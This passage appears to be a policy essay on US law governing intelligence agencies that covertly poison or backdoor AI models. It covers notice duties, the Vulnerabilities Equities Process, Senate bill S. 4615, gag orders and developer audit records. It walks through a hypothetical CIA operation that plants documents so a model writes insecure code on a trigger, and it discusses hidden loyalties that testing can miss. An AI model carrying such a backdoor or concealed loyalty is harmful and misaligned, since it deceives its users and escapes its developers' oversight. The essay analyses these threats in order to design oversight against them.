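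Even good evidence of surveillance may not be enough to keep a case in court. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, had evidence that the NSA was copying some of its internet traffic, and in 2021 a federal appeals court accepted that this might give it standing to sue. The court still ended the case because the NSA could not defend itself without revealing secrets. Press reports might not help either. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm that the CIA had run a prison in Poland, even though the prison had been widely reported for years. The British tribunal took the opposite approach in the case over Apple's secret notice.

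A developer that overcame these obstacles might still receive no money. Nobody can sue the US government for damages without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many wrongs by federal employees, but not for deceit or for decisions that involve policy judgement. Suing the officials personally would be no easier, because the Supreme Court has limited damages claims against federal officers.

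The data supplier could not easily sue either. Since 1876 the Supreme Court has barred lawsuits over secret agreements to spy, so the supplier would have no remedy if the NSA broke a promise to pay or protect it.

### The case for secrecy

Defenders of the present system can fairly say that telling the developer or the public would destroy the operation. The ministry would stop using the model, and other governments might give up American models. A public account of how the NSA hid its examples would also show other states how to do the same. Elected members of both parties can already hear about secret programmes without causing this harm, and many countries' legislatures are told much less.

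Secret oversight has also worked. In 2011 the surveillance court, sitting in private, found that part of the NSA's internet surveillance violated the Fourth Amendment because it collected Americans' domestic messages. Without being forced by a leak or lawsuit, the NSA changed its procedures and later deleted data it had already collected.

This is the best evidence for the existing system, but it comes from surveillance, where a court must approve the rules and can refuse to renew them. No judge has a similar role when an agency alters a model. The intelligence committees would be the main outside check, and they might receive only a short briefing that describes the backdoor as routine intelligence collection.

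### Can the government test for its own backdoors?

The NSA now also helps the government test advanced models, so its testers might receive the altered model before release. If they already know about the backdoor, they can't report it without ruining their colleagues' operation. If they discover it during testing, the agency must choose between warning the developer and protecting the operation. Either way, the developer may take a clean result as reassurance.

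The Foundation for American Innovation sees a conflict of interest when the executive branch tests models for loyalties that could benefit it. The foundation worries more about models that favour the president or officials than about foreign intelligence operations, but the problem is similar. Classified results make the conflict worse, because outsiders can't tell what the testers looked for.

Banerjee and Aarne want intelligence agencies to test developers' security by attacking it. These tests would be valuable because few private firms can imitate a capable foreign spy service. But they would also show the NSA how to get into each developer's training pipeline. To reduce that risk, the developer could agree on the limits of each test with the agency in writing, receive all the findings, and treat any intrusion outside those limits as a real attack. Agencies could also keep the testers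 away from operations against AI models for a few years. The other half of the proposal, in which private firms try to poison models, creates less of a conflict.

Independent auditors could start sooner. The Foundation for American Innovation wants researchers and nonprofits to begin with the commercial models that congressional offices use. It argues that audits would help developers, who could tell an official who asked them to build a hidden loyalty into a model that auditors would catch it. That is too optimistic unless the auditors can examine the weights and training data, because questioning a model can easily miss a hidden loyalty.

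Some private evaluators now have that kind of access at OpenAI, but only with the company's permission, which is a weakness if its leaders are cooperating with an agency. S. 4615 would give outside researchers a place to test models before release. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would run it, so researchers looking for an NSA backdoor would be working on the NSA's equipment.

The foundation mainly proposes a testing office that answers to Congress, either within the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or as a new body. It would test the models that the government uses, report to Congress and publish what it could. The GAO already does some work on intelligence, and the Senate committee's report directs it to audit how the agencies help to vet Chinese students' visa applications. But the GAO has little experience of testing frontier models, and Congress would have to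 give the office a legal right of access to weights and training data.

The office could test models and report on them, but it probably could not forbid an agency to use one. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't give executive powers to an official whom only Congress can remove, such as the head of the GAO. A congressional majority loyal to the president might also discourage politically awkward tests, so the office would need secure funding and a director whom neither party could easily dismiss.

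A congressional tester might also accidentally expose a lawful operation. If it found the ministry backdoor, it could first report privately to the intelligence committees, which could check whether the NSA had told them about it.

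## When must an agency tell the developer?

US law rarely requires an intelligence agency to tell a developer that someone has watched or altered its training. If the agency itself secretly altered the training, the law does not require it to tell the developer. If a foreign state did it, the FBI should normally tell the developer once the FBI is investigating a crime. If an agency has only found a weakness, officials may have to consider telling the developer, but they can decide to keep it secret.

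| What the agency knows | What US law requires now | Where US law requires nothing |
|---|---|---|
| It watched or altered the training itself | Notice of a search under a criminal warrant, which a judge can delay | Covert action, spying abroad and most secret searches for foreign intelligence |
| A foreign state did so | Criminal investigators must identify and inform victims. A 2013 presidential order also tells agencies to report threats to specific targets | No statute makes an intelligence agency warn the developer |
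| A weakness would let someone do so | Possibly a review of whether to disclose it | Disclosure itself |

### What the law requires now

After an agency secretly searches a developer's servers under FISA, the foreign intelligence surveillance law, the government must tell the developer if it plans to use what it found against the developer in an official proceeding. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise a search before a judge approves it. If no judge then approves it, the court must normally notify the Americans named in the application, who can include companies. If the government shows good cause, the court can delay this notice for up to 90 days and later drop it. After a secret search of an American's home, the attorney general must inform the person once national security no longer requires secrecy, but this rule doesn't cover a company's offices or data centres. So FISA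 doesn't require anyone to tell the developer if a judge approved the search and the government never uses the results in a proceeding. No statute requires notice if the agency altered the training data instead of searching it.

The rules are a little better for the developer when a foreign state is responsible. Since 1990 federal investigators have had to identify the victims of a crime and tell them what help is available, as soon as they can do so without interfering with the investigation. A company that has lost money can be a victim, though it can't sue officials who fail to inform it. But this duty doesn't apply to an NSA analyst who learns from an intercepted message that Russia has poisoned a dataset, because the analyst is not running a criminal investigation.

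President Barack Obama's 2013 order on critical infrastructure goes further, directing agencies to write unclassified reports on cyber threats to specific American targets and deliver them quickly to those targets. This is the closest thing to a general duty to warn a developer, but it allows for the need to protect intelligence sources and operations, and no developer can enforce it. Officials might also doubt that a few hundred misleading web pages count as a "cyber threat".

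Congress has required the NSA to publish general guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage, according to *Policy Intelligence Authorization Act FY26*, a summary by the government supplier Carahsoft. A developer would not learn from such guidance that its own dataset had been poisoned. In 2022 the U.S. Senate passed a bill to reform federal agencies' own information security that included rules on notifying private organisations affected by incidents, but it never became law.

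### How officials decide whether to disclose a flaw

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the US government's procedure for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a security flaw or keep the flaw secret for use in spying, police work or military operations. "Equities" are the agencies' competing interests. The process began in 2010, and the White House published its current charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process*, in November 2017. It favours disclosure unless the government has "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

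A flaw enters the process if the government has newly discovered it and neither the maker nor the public knows about it. The process then works as follows:

1. The agency that found the flaw submits it to the NSA, which acts as the secretariat, and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
2. The NSA notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Any agency with an interest has five business days to agree or object. If one objects, the agencies have seven business days to discuss it.
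4. If they still disagree, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. It meets at least monthly.
5. An agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency normally tells the maker within seven business days. If the decision is to withhold, the board reconsiders it every year.

The board has ten members: the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense, the CIA, the budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and the FBI through the Justice Department. No company has a seat, though the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, could argue for AI developers' interests.

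The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence and police work, including whether another method would do the same job. It also considers relations with industry and other countries. The board can choose an option between full disclosure and silence, such as having officials tell the maker indirectly or publishing advice that protects users without revealing the flaw.

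An agency can keep a flaw out of the normal review because of an agreement with a partner or the sensitivity of an operation, though it must keep a record and inform the board's chair. A purchase can have the same effect. In 2016, the FBI said it could not submit the method it had bought to unlock the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone because it had not bought the technical details. The charter also excludes some misuse of a product's ordinary features, and an agency could argue that this exclusion covers prompts that bypass a model's safety training.

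The process is also easy to change. When the White House published the charter, Andi Wilson of the think tank New America told FCW that it was "policy not law" and that any administration could alter it (*White House goes public with bug disclosure policy*, 2017). Congress has since legislated only on reporting. Under section 3316a of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the intelligence committees receive a secret annual count of the flaws that agencies submitted, disclosed and excluded from review. The public is entitled to know only how many flaws were disclosed and how many the makers are known to have fixed.

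ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gives the first figure as 39 for the 2023 fiscal year and the second as "unknown", because the intelligence agencies don't collect it. Officials had first considered ten of the 39 disclosed flaws in earlier years. Senator Ron Wyden published the document, according to Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, and no later figures appear to be public. The number of flaws submitted for review is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether agencies disclosed nearly all of them or only a few.

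An agency that keeps a software flaw secret can cause serious harm to bystanders. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after someone stole the NSA's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. Two months later, criminals used the stolen tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals that had not installed the fix.

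### What section 710 would change

Section 710 of S. 4615, the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for 2027, would give the NSA's director 90 days to "evaluate whether the existing Vulnerabilities Equities Process sufficiently accommodates" AI security vulnerabilities and report to the congressional intelligence committees. The section would not itself require anyone to tell a developer anything.

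If the director found the existing process inadequate, and found that such flaws "present public interest considerations meriting review", the director "shall establish a process" for reviewing them within 30 days. Otherwise, the director would not have to create one. The director would have to consult the CIA and the FBI, which also use flaws in their work, but not the Commerce Department or any developer.

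The bill defines an AI security vulnerability as "a weakness in an artificial intelligence system" that a third party could exploit, without authorisation, to subvert the system's "privacy, integrity, or availability". The techniques it lists include "poisoning attacks" and attacks on a model's safety training. That would make it harder for an agency to treat a way around safety training as just misuse of a feature. But the bill lists these attacks as ways of exploiting a weakness, so what an attack leaves behind is not necessarily a vulnerability.

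| What the agency finds | Is it a vulnerability under section 710? |
|---|---|
| A developer's data filter reliably lets a certain kind of poisoned document through | Probably, if the filter counts as part of the AI system |
| Poisoned documents on a website that no developer has yet used | Probably not. They are a threat to a system, not a weakness in one |
| A trained model with a backdoor whose trigger someone else could discover | Yes |
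| A model with a slant, or a secret loyalty that needs no trigger | Doubtful. The model already misbehaves, so nobody has to exploit it |

The existing reporting statute's definition is wider in one respect, because it includes a weakness that could affect the integrity of information even if nobody exploits it. A hidden bias fits that wording better, although a lawyer could still object that it is not a "weakness in an information system".

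It is unclear whether either definition covers a backdoor that the agency itself planted. The charter covers flaws that the government has "newly discovered", which doesn't describe a flaw the agency created. An agency might also argue that a presidential finding authorised the backdoor. That argument is weaker if a foreign spy could find and use the trigger, because the finding would not authorise the spy's use of it. Congress could settle the matter by expanding the definition to include hidden behaviour that anyone, including a US agency, has introduced through training.

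Another question in Section 710 is whether reviewing AI flaws would produce "an unduly large volume of notifications to affected vendors". Officials have reason to worry about this, because public disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google research reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Michael Daniel, who oversaw the equities process as Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the process must change because of the number of flaws AI is finding.

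However, most of these are flaws in ordinary software, some of them found by AI, while section 710 mainly concerns flaws in AI systems. The government already has a separate channel for ordinary software flaws, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. The Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Pentagon use it to check reports of AI-discovered flaws and pass them to software makers, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Experts interviewed for Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* said that the government had oversold Gold Eagle, but that it might help organisations decide what to fix first.

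A developer could receive thousands of reports about prompts that get around its safeguards, but probably very few showing that a state had altered its training data. An agency could sensibly group the prompt reports into regular bulletins and send any report of altered training data at once.

Section 710 was still a proposal in early December 2026, because Congress had passed neither S. 4615 nor the defence bill that might include it. ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* describes plans in the House bill to share more information about AI threats, but mentions no equivalent of section 710.

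### A proposal to share warnings about foreign attacks

Section 701 of the same Senate bill would be more useful to a developer attacked by a foreign state. It would set up a three-year pilot in which the NSA could share intelligence with AI companies, including signs that someone had compromised their training data. The NSA would write versions of the intelligence that hid its sources. But the NSA could choose what to share, so the developer would still have no right to a warning.

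The pilot would cover only companies that supply an intelligence agency or the Pentagon. If the Pentagon excluded a developer, as it did Anthropic, that developer might miss a warning unless it still supplied an intelligence agency. The bill also requires a participant to be "a United States citizen", a term not usually used for companies, which could cause disputes about who qualifies.

A company in the pilot could not share the intelligence with outsiders without the NSA's permission. It might learn that a supplier had sold it poisoned data but be unable to tell the supplier or another developer that had bought the same dataset. The pilot also covers only foreign threats, so a developer would not learn about an American operation through it.

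In addition to the pilot, the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the bill directs the FBI and the government's main counterintelligence centre to plan threat briefings for AI developers and researchers. The committee also supports faster security clearances, or one-time access to classified information, for leading developers. These directions are not statutory duties, but agencies have good reason to follow the wishes of a committee that oversees them.

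### How other rules handle delayed notice

Under US law, a judge can let police search a place and notify its owner later if there is reasonable cause to believe that immediate notice would, for example, endanger someone or lead to the destruction of evidence. Police must notify the owner within 30 days of the search unless the facts justify a later date. A judge can grant extensions, usually of up to 90 days each, but police must justify each one with up-to-date facts.

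This system allows secrecy but requires officials to keep proving that it is necessary. It would not transfer perfectly to intelligence work, because a foreign operation may last for years, whereas a criminal investigation usually leads to a decision about charges. But both could follow the basic rule that secrecy ends unless someone outside the investigation extends it.

The FBI used delayed notice in an operation that changed private computers. In early 2021, hackers broke into thousands of Microsoft Exchange mail servers and left behind web shells, small programs that let them get back in. Many owners removed the web shells, but hundreds of American servers were still infected in April. A federal court in Texas then let the FBI copy the web shells as evidence and send each one a command that made the server delete it. The FBI did this without asking the owners first.

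The court allowed the FBI to delay notice for up to 30 days, but the Justice Department announced the operation within a few days. The FBI emailed the owners it could identify and asked internet providers to contact other owners. It also warned owners that it had not fixed the underlying flaws or looked for other malicious software.

Officials would find a backdoor in an AI model harder to remove cleanly than a web shell, which is a separate file. The backdoor is spread through the model's weights, and trying to remove it could damage the model's other abilities. The developer would therefore have to do most of the repair, so prompt notice is more important than it was for the mail servers.

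Intelligence agencies already have one strong duty to warn. *Intelligence Community Directive 191* (2015) applies when an agency has credible and specific information about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. The agency must warn the intended victim, American or foreign, or the people responsible for protecting them. It can deliver the warning anonymously or through someone else.

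A senior official can waive the duty if a warning would unduly endanger sources, methods or operations. Outsiders have little way to check how often this happens. In 2021 a federal appeals court let agencies refuse to say whether they had records about warning Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi journalist whom Saudi agents murdered in 2018.

The directive would seldom help an AI developer. It might apply if a foreign state had poisoned a hospital's model to kill patients, but it would not apply if an American operation accidentally made the same model dangerous, because nobody would have intended the harm.

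In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state need not always tell people afterwards that it had put them under surveillance, because the danger that prompted the surveillance may last for years and notice could reveal how an agency works. In later cases, including *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006), it held that the state should tell them as soon as it can without jeopardising the purpose of the surveillance. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the court found Russia's safeguards inadequate, partly because of the lack of notice.

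A state may not have to notify people of surveillance if they can bring a complaint without being notified. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the court accepted that Britain's surveillance tribunal could provide an effective remedy because anyone who suspected surveillance could apply to it. That kind of remedy is less helpful to an AI developer. A political activist may well suspect surveillance, but a developer whose model passes its tests has no particular reason to suspect poisoned data.

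A duty to notify can also fail in practice. Swedish law required officials to give notice of signals intelligence in some cases, but by the time the European Court of Human Rights considered the law in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), secrecy rules had prevented them from ever doing so. The duty also did not cover companies.

### An operation spreads to an American model

Suppose the CIA has a valid finding and secretly places 600 documents on Chinese programming websites. It wants a Chinese developer's next model to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain naval supply system. A public web archive copies the sites, and an American developer trains on the archive. Eight months later, CIA testers find that the American model has the same backdoor and that the names of some American shipping systems also trigger it.

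| Question | Existing US law | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to tell the developer? | Mainly the CIA or the president. The equities process might apply | A board of several agencies. The CIA could argue its case but not vote |
| Who can receive secret details? | People with a clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know, with an exception for some emergencies | At least the head of security and an engineer who controls the training data |
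| What must the notice contain? | Nothing, because the law requires no notice | Data sources, dates, affected versions and a way to test the repair |
| What can stay secret? | Everything | The target, the purpose, the agency and its sources |
| When must delay end? | There is no deadline | After 30 days, unless someone outside the CIA extends it |

The equities process might apply because the CIA, although it planted the original backdoor, has discovered a new weakness in the American model. But the CIA could invoke the exception for sensitive operations. A better board would give CISA and the Commerce Department votes, because they have more reason to protect American companies and users. If the board voted to tell the developer, only the president should be able to overrule that decision, in writing and with notice to the intelligence committees.

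The notice needs to reach someone at the developer who can search the dataset and someone who can stop a release, not only the chief executive. The company should also be able to consult a lawyer. If none of these people has a clearance, the government could give them temporary access, but a notice that contains no secrets would be better.

To repair the model, the developer would need:

- **The data sources.** The CIA should provide the web addresses and digital fingerprints of the 600 documents. Fingerprints find exact copies, but the developer would also need some of the text to find translations and edited versions.
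- **The dates.** If the developer knows when the documents were online, it can work out which copies of the archive contain them. Its own logs should then show when the model trained on them.
- **The affected versions.** The CIA should say which models it tested and which ones reacted. The developer can then check smaller models trained on their answers.
- **The behaviour.** Without the trigger, or something close to it, the developer can't tell whether a repair has worked.

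Removing the documents from the dataset would protect future models but not change the existing weights. If the documents entered late in training, the developer could return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain from there. If they entered early, this could cost almost as much as building a new model. The developer might instead fine-tune the model further, which can weaken a backdoor but may not remove it, and add a filter in the meantime.

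The trigger is the hardest thing to share because it names the Chinese target. The CIA could give the developer the American names that also set off the backdoor and keep the Chinese name secret. Government testers could then check the repaired model against the original trigger. The developer would still be relying partly on the agency that caused the problem, so an independent tester with a security clearance should also check the result.

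The notice need not name the CIA, but it should not falsely blame Russia or anyone else, because that could lead the developer to search the wrong data or accuse an innocent supplier. It could say that the government has reliable evidence of poisoned documents and can't discuss who wrote them.

The 30-day limit comes from the rules for search warrants. Each extension could last up to 90 days and would require new evidence that notice would cause serious harm. The delay should end immediately if the backdoor threatens lives or someone else starts to exploit it. It should also end when the CIA's operation finishes, or before the developer releases another affected model. After 180 days, only the president should be able to extend the delay, because by then the developer may have built several more models from the same data.

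### Objections to mandatory notice

Intelligence officials would raise the serious objection that even a carefully written notice could expose their sources and methods. A list of 600 documents could help China identify the writers' habits, find other documents by the same people and discover the real target. The agency might lose years of work, and someone who had helped it could go to prison.

But a general exception for sources and methods, like the one in the duty to warn, would cover almost every case in which an agency had planted the documents itself. A fairer rule would make the agency show what specific harm the notice would cause and why a less detailed notice would not avoid it. The president could also require a plan for notifying bystanders before approving an operation. If the agency could not repair the damage without exposing its sources, that would be a good reason to choose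 a different operation, or one less likely to spread.

A developer's staff might also leak the notice. The risk grows with each person who learns of it, and an engineer angry that the government has damaged the company's model may call a journalist. The government can reduce this risk by telling only a few people and leaving out details they don't need for the repair. But if it tells no one, the developer's researchers could find the backdoor and publish it without knowing that they were exposing an American operation.

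Telling the developer privately is also safer than announcing a flaw to everyone. Help Net Security describes a case in which attackers exploited a flaw within four days of its announcement. A developer that hosts its model can fix the flaw for all customers before anyone else learns of it. If the developer has published the weights, it can't update other people's copies, so it will eventually need to warn them, and an attacker may see the warning.

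Foreign ownership makes it harder to notify a developer. If the American developer were a subsidiary of the Chinese company that the CIA had targeted, notice would defeat the operation. But foreign ownership alone is a poor reason to withhold notice. A company from an allied country, such as Mistral, may have many American customers, and the duty to warn about threats to life already covers foreigners.

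If the developer is in an allied country, the US government could send the notice through its government, though this would reveal the operation to another intelligence service. If a rival state controls the developer, officials could ask the web archive to remove the documents without explaining who wrote them, which would help protect models that had not yet been trained. Americans already using an affected model would still need a warning, so officials could advise them not to use it for sensitive code.

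## What can a developer tell its users and the public?

A developer may tell its users that a government asked it to change a model unless a legal order, secrecy agreement or classification rule forbids it. Gag orders on surveillance demands would rarely cover such a request, because those demands seek information about users. But few laws would require the developer to disclose the request, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on government requests that cover only user data.

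| What happened | May a US developer tell the public? |
|---|---|
| The FBI demanded a user's account details and imposed a gag | Only as part of a broad numerical range |
| An official asked for different training data, with no order or secrecy agreement | Yes |
| An agency asked for the change under a classified contract | Not the classified details |
| Britain ordered the change in a secret notice | Only with a minister's permission |
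| The developer found poisoned data by itself | Usually yes |

### Gag orders on surveillance demands

The FBI can use a national security letter to demand limited customer records, such as account details, from a communications company without going to a judge. *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023), a federal appeals court ruling, explains how the FBI can also bar the company from disclosing the demand. A senior FBI official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomacy. The company may then tell only its lawyers, the staff who must carry out the demand and anyone else the FBI permits. Surveillance orders under FISA also require secrecy, and companies challenge them in the surveillance court.

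To challenge the gag on a letter, the company only has to notify the government, which then has 30 days to ask a federal court to uphold the gag. The gag stays in force during the case. Under the law, as published on FindLaw, the judge must uphold the gag if there is "reason to believe" that disclosure may cause one of the listed harms. The judge can read the government's classified evidence without showing it to the company.

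Companies may publish rough totals of these demands, in one of four formats that the U.S. Congress set in 2015. The format with the narrowest bands reports all demands in a year in bands of 100, starting with 0–99, and the company must wait a year to publish it. Under two of the other formats, a company must leave out the first FISA orders about a new product for 540 days, according to FindLaw. The public could therefore learn about surveillance of a new AI service long after it began.

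Twitter wanted to publish exact numbers for the second half of 2013, including any zeros. The FBI refused, and the appeals court agreed that foreign adversaries could use exact numbers to work out which services were safe to use. Although one of Twitter's lawyers had passed the background check for a security clearance, the government would not show him the classified evidence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference". In January 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (The Washington Times, 2024).

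The ruling helps a developer more if it discovers the tampering itself, because the court treated information a company acquired on its own differently from secrets it learned through a government demand. In *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), the Supreme Court held that Florida could not permanently stop a grand jury witness from repeating his own testimony. A developer that found 500 poisoned examples through its own logs could make a similar argument. The 2009 executive order on classification also covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, so an agency would struggle to classify the developer's logs afterwards.

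### Classified contracts

Secrecy is much harder to avoid if the developer learns of a change through classified work. An engineer with a clearance can't explain the change to an uncleared colleague, even one responsible for the model's safety. Rules for defence contractors require the company's most senior manager to hold a clearance, but this doesn't give the manager a right to know about every programme. The company can formally exclude other executives and directors from access.

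Information normally stays classified for ten years, and an official can extend this to 25. By then the model would be obsolete. A developer would do better to negotiate disclosure before it signs, for example by requiring the agency to agree to an unclassified public statement about any change that reaches the public model.

### Warrant canaries

Some companies try to get around gag orders with a "warrant canary", a regularly published statement that they have not received a certain kind of secret demand. If they receive one, they remove the statement and leave readers to infer why.

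EFF's *What is a warrant canary?* argues that canaries are legal because the government may be able to compel silence but should not be able to compel a lie. When EFF wrote this in 2014, no court had upheld a canary, and no ruling seems to have settled the matter since. When Reddit's canary disappeared in 2016, a commenter on Schneier's *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died* pointed out that a court could treat the removal as a breach of the gag, since the removal is meant to reveal the demand. EFF advises companies to ask a court for permission to stop publishing the canary.

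A warrant canary can cover changes to a product as well as demands for data. One software maker on EFF's list said that it had not put backdoors in its software and had "not received any requests for doing so". An AI developer could similarly say that no government had asked it to change a public model and hide the change from users. A broader claim that no government had ever influenced its training would be false if the developer retrains models after government tests.

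A developer could easily publish a regular statement that it knows of no covert government influence over its models, and remove the statement if that changed. But readers would learn little from the removal, because they would not know which model had changed or how. The statement would also work only once, since the company couldn't remove it again if a second agency intervened. And executives who didn't know that an intelligence agency was working through two of their engineers could honestly keep publishing it.

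### What developers report and promise

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for account information, 146 for content such as conversations and 28 emergency requests between January and June 2026, up from 224, 75 and 10 in the previous six months. Anthropic received 20 requests for account information and two for content in the second half of 2025. Both companies report national security demands as ranges, with 0–249 for OpenAI in the second half of 2025 and 0–99 for Anthropic in 2024. Because both ranges include zero, they don't show whether either company received any.

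Neither company's report has a category for requests to change a model or hand over training data. Anthropic promises to notify users when a government requests their data, unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency. Its report contains no similar promise to people whose model has changed.

Developers have disclosed other kinds of government influence when they were free to do so. Bernama, Malaysia's news agency, carried statements by OpenAI and Anthropic about the US government's restrictions on their models in June 2026. Anthropic also gave a short public account of a training change made for a government. When it announced its Claude Gov models in 2025, it said it had built them on feedback from government customers and that they refused less often when handling classified material.

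OpenAI has made the most relevant promises about hidden changes. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says it is "committing to further transparency when we further adapt model behavior in significant ways", and gives local laws as an example of why it might do so. The promise would cover many changes that a government requested, but it applies only to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. The October 2026 revision left these principles unchanged, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

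OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec states that the public version may omit details but is "fully consistent with our intended model behavior". A secret loyalty approved by OpenAI's leaders would make that statement false. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that in products like ChatGPT the company will "never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity". System messages are standing instructions to the model, so this promise does not cover bias that OpenAI introduces through training.

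OpenAI published *Principles for National Security Partnerships* in July 2026. The company says it will not support using its tools to evade oversight, and it suggests audit logs for high-risk uses. The principles cover what agencies do with a model, but not what OpenAI will disclose if an agency asks it to change how a model is trained.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude instructs it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", in a passage that *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes. This instruction could make a secret loyalty harder to use, but whoever controls the training could train Claude to ignore it. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so customers can't assume that it describes a specialised government version.

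*The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) argues that Anthropic's constitutional language may obscure who is accountable for what Claude does. That criticism has merit in the case of government requests. If Anthropic promised to report them, outsiders could hold it to that promise.

### Do existing disclosure laws apply?

| Rule | What a developer might have to disclose | Who would learn of it | Main gap |
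|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident, within 15 days | State officials | Tampering with weights counts only if it causes death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident, within 72 hours | State officials | Aimed at severe harm, not political slant |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, within five days | The EU's AI Office | Voluntary, and a change that managers accept is not a breach |
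| Consumer protection law | Facts that make its public claims misleading | Customers | Needs a claim specific enough to be false |
| Securities law | A material cyber incident, within four business days | Investors | Filings can't contain classified information |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so an operation with a valid presidential finding might not count as a catastrophic risk. Developers can also redact their published documents to protect national security.

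If a foreign agency broke in and changed a model's weights, a developer that had signed the EU code would have to tell the AI Office, even if nobody had been hurt. Neither the code nor the state laws would generally require the developer to tell its users.

Consumer protection law may apply more broadly, because it does not depend on a catastrophe. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices, including omissions that mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. If OpenAI secretly trained a public model to support a government's tariffs while still publishing its statement about intended behaviour, the commission would have a plausible case. But the president appoints the commissioners, and customers can't sue under the Act. State attorneys general, and sometimes customers, could use state laws instead.

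Vague promises would be harder to enforce. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* argues that Claude's constitution is a training tool, not a source of legal liability. A court might still treat a specific factual claim in such a document differently from an aspiration.

Listed developers, such as Google's parent Alphabet, also have duties to investors, but they need not announce every important fact. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main rule against misleading investors. Silence can violate it when it turns something the company has said into a half-truth. So a company could break the rule by warning investors that governments "might" seek secret changes if one already had.

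These duties also have national security exceptions. The attorney general can delay a report of a cyber incident. An agency's head, acting under presidential authority, can give a company cooperating with the agency a written exemption from the rules on accurate financial records and accounting controls. The company could use that exemption to hide an agency's payment to it, but not to excuse a misleading statement to investors.

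### Company whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that a catastrophic risk is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public. An engineer who objected to a model's political slant would probably not meet either condition. The state's general whistleblower law covers more people, but the engineer would need reason to believe that someone had broken a law.

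In the EU, whistleblower protections now cover breaches of the AI Act, but they do not override national laws on classified information.

In the United States, company employees who give classified information to the press risk prosecution, just as agency staff do. Counsel Stack's *Disclosure of classified information* reproduces a statute that forbids giving an unauthorised person classified information about codes or ciphers. It also covers communications intelligence, so it could apply to disclosing a backdoor that the NSA used to read a foreign ministry's messages. Employees of intelligence contractors can instead complain to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. The law forbids reprisals against them but leaves enforcement to the president, whose own programme may be the subject of the complaint.

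Congress could create a better route for reporting covert influence on AI training. After claims that agencies were hiding programmes on unidentified flying objects, it set up an official channel for reporting such programmes. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a legal reference site, an authorised disclosure through that channel breaks neither a nondisclosure agreement nor the secrecy laws. A similar channel for AI training would let an engineer report a classified request without first working out whether the request was lawful.

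### Records that would make disclosure possible

A developer can't disclose a change it can't trace. It would need four kinds of record or control:

- **Data provenance.** For each batch of data, the developer records the source, the date, the filters it passed through and a digital fingerprint.
- **Signed change logs.** Each entry identifies a change to data, code, scoring rules or weights and carries the digital signature of whoever approved it. It also contains a fingerprint of the previous entry, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain.
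- **Two-person approval.** A training run can't start until someone from a different team has approved its data and settings. One recruited engineer could then no longer add examples alone.
- **Outside audit.** An auditor picks a released model, traces it back through the logs and checks whether the approved data matches what the developer used.

Ordinary logs show who made a change but not who asked for it. A developer should therefore also record every government request about training, including phone calls to executives, and link each request to any change that followed. Without that link, an auditor might see only that two authorised people removed 2,000 economics examples for "quality reasons".

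Two-person approval does little if the chief executive orders both people to approve. An auditor who can interview staff and read correspondence with officials has a better chance of noticing such an order. If secrecy rules stop the auditor from seeing part of the pipeline, the auditor should say in the public report that the assurance is incomplete, but need not say why.

### Would publishing the records help attackers?

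Full publication would help attackers a good deal. Details of data sources and filters would make it easier to poison the training data, and a foreign intelligence service could use the names of people who approve changes to decide whom to recruit.

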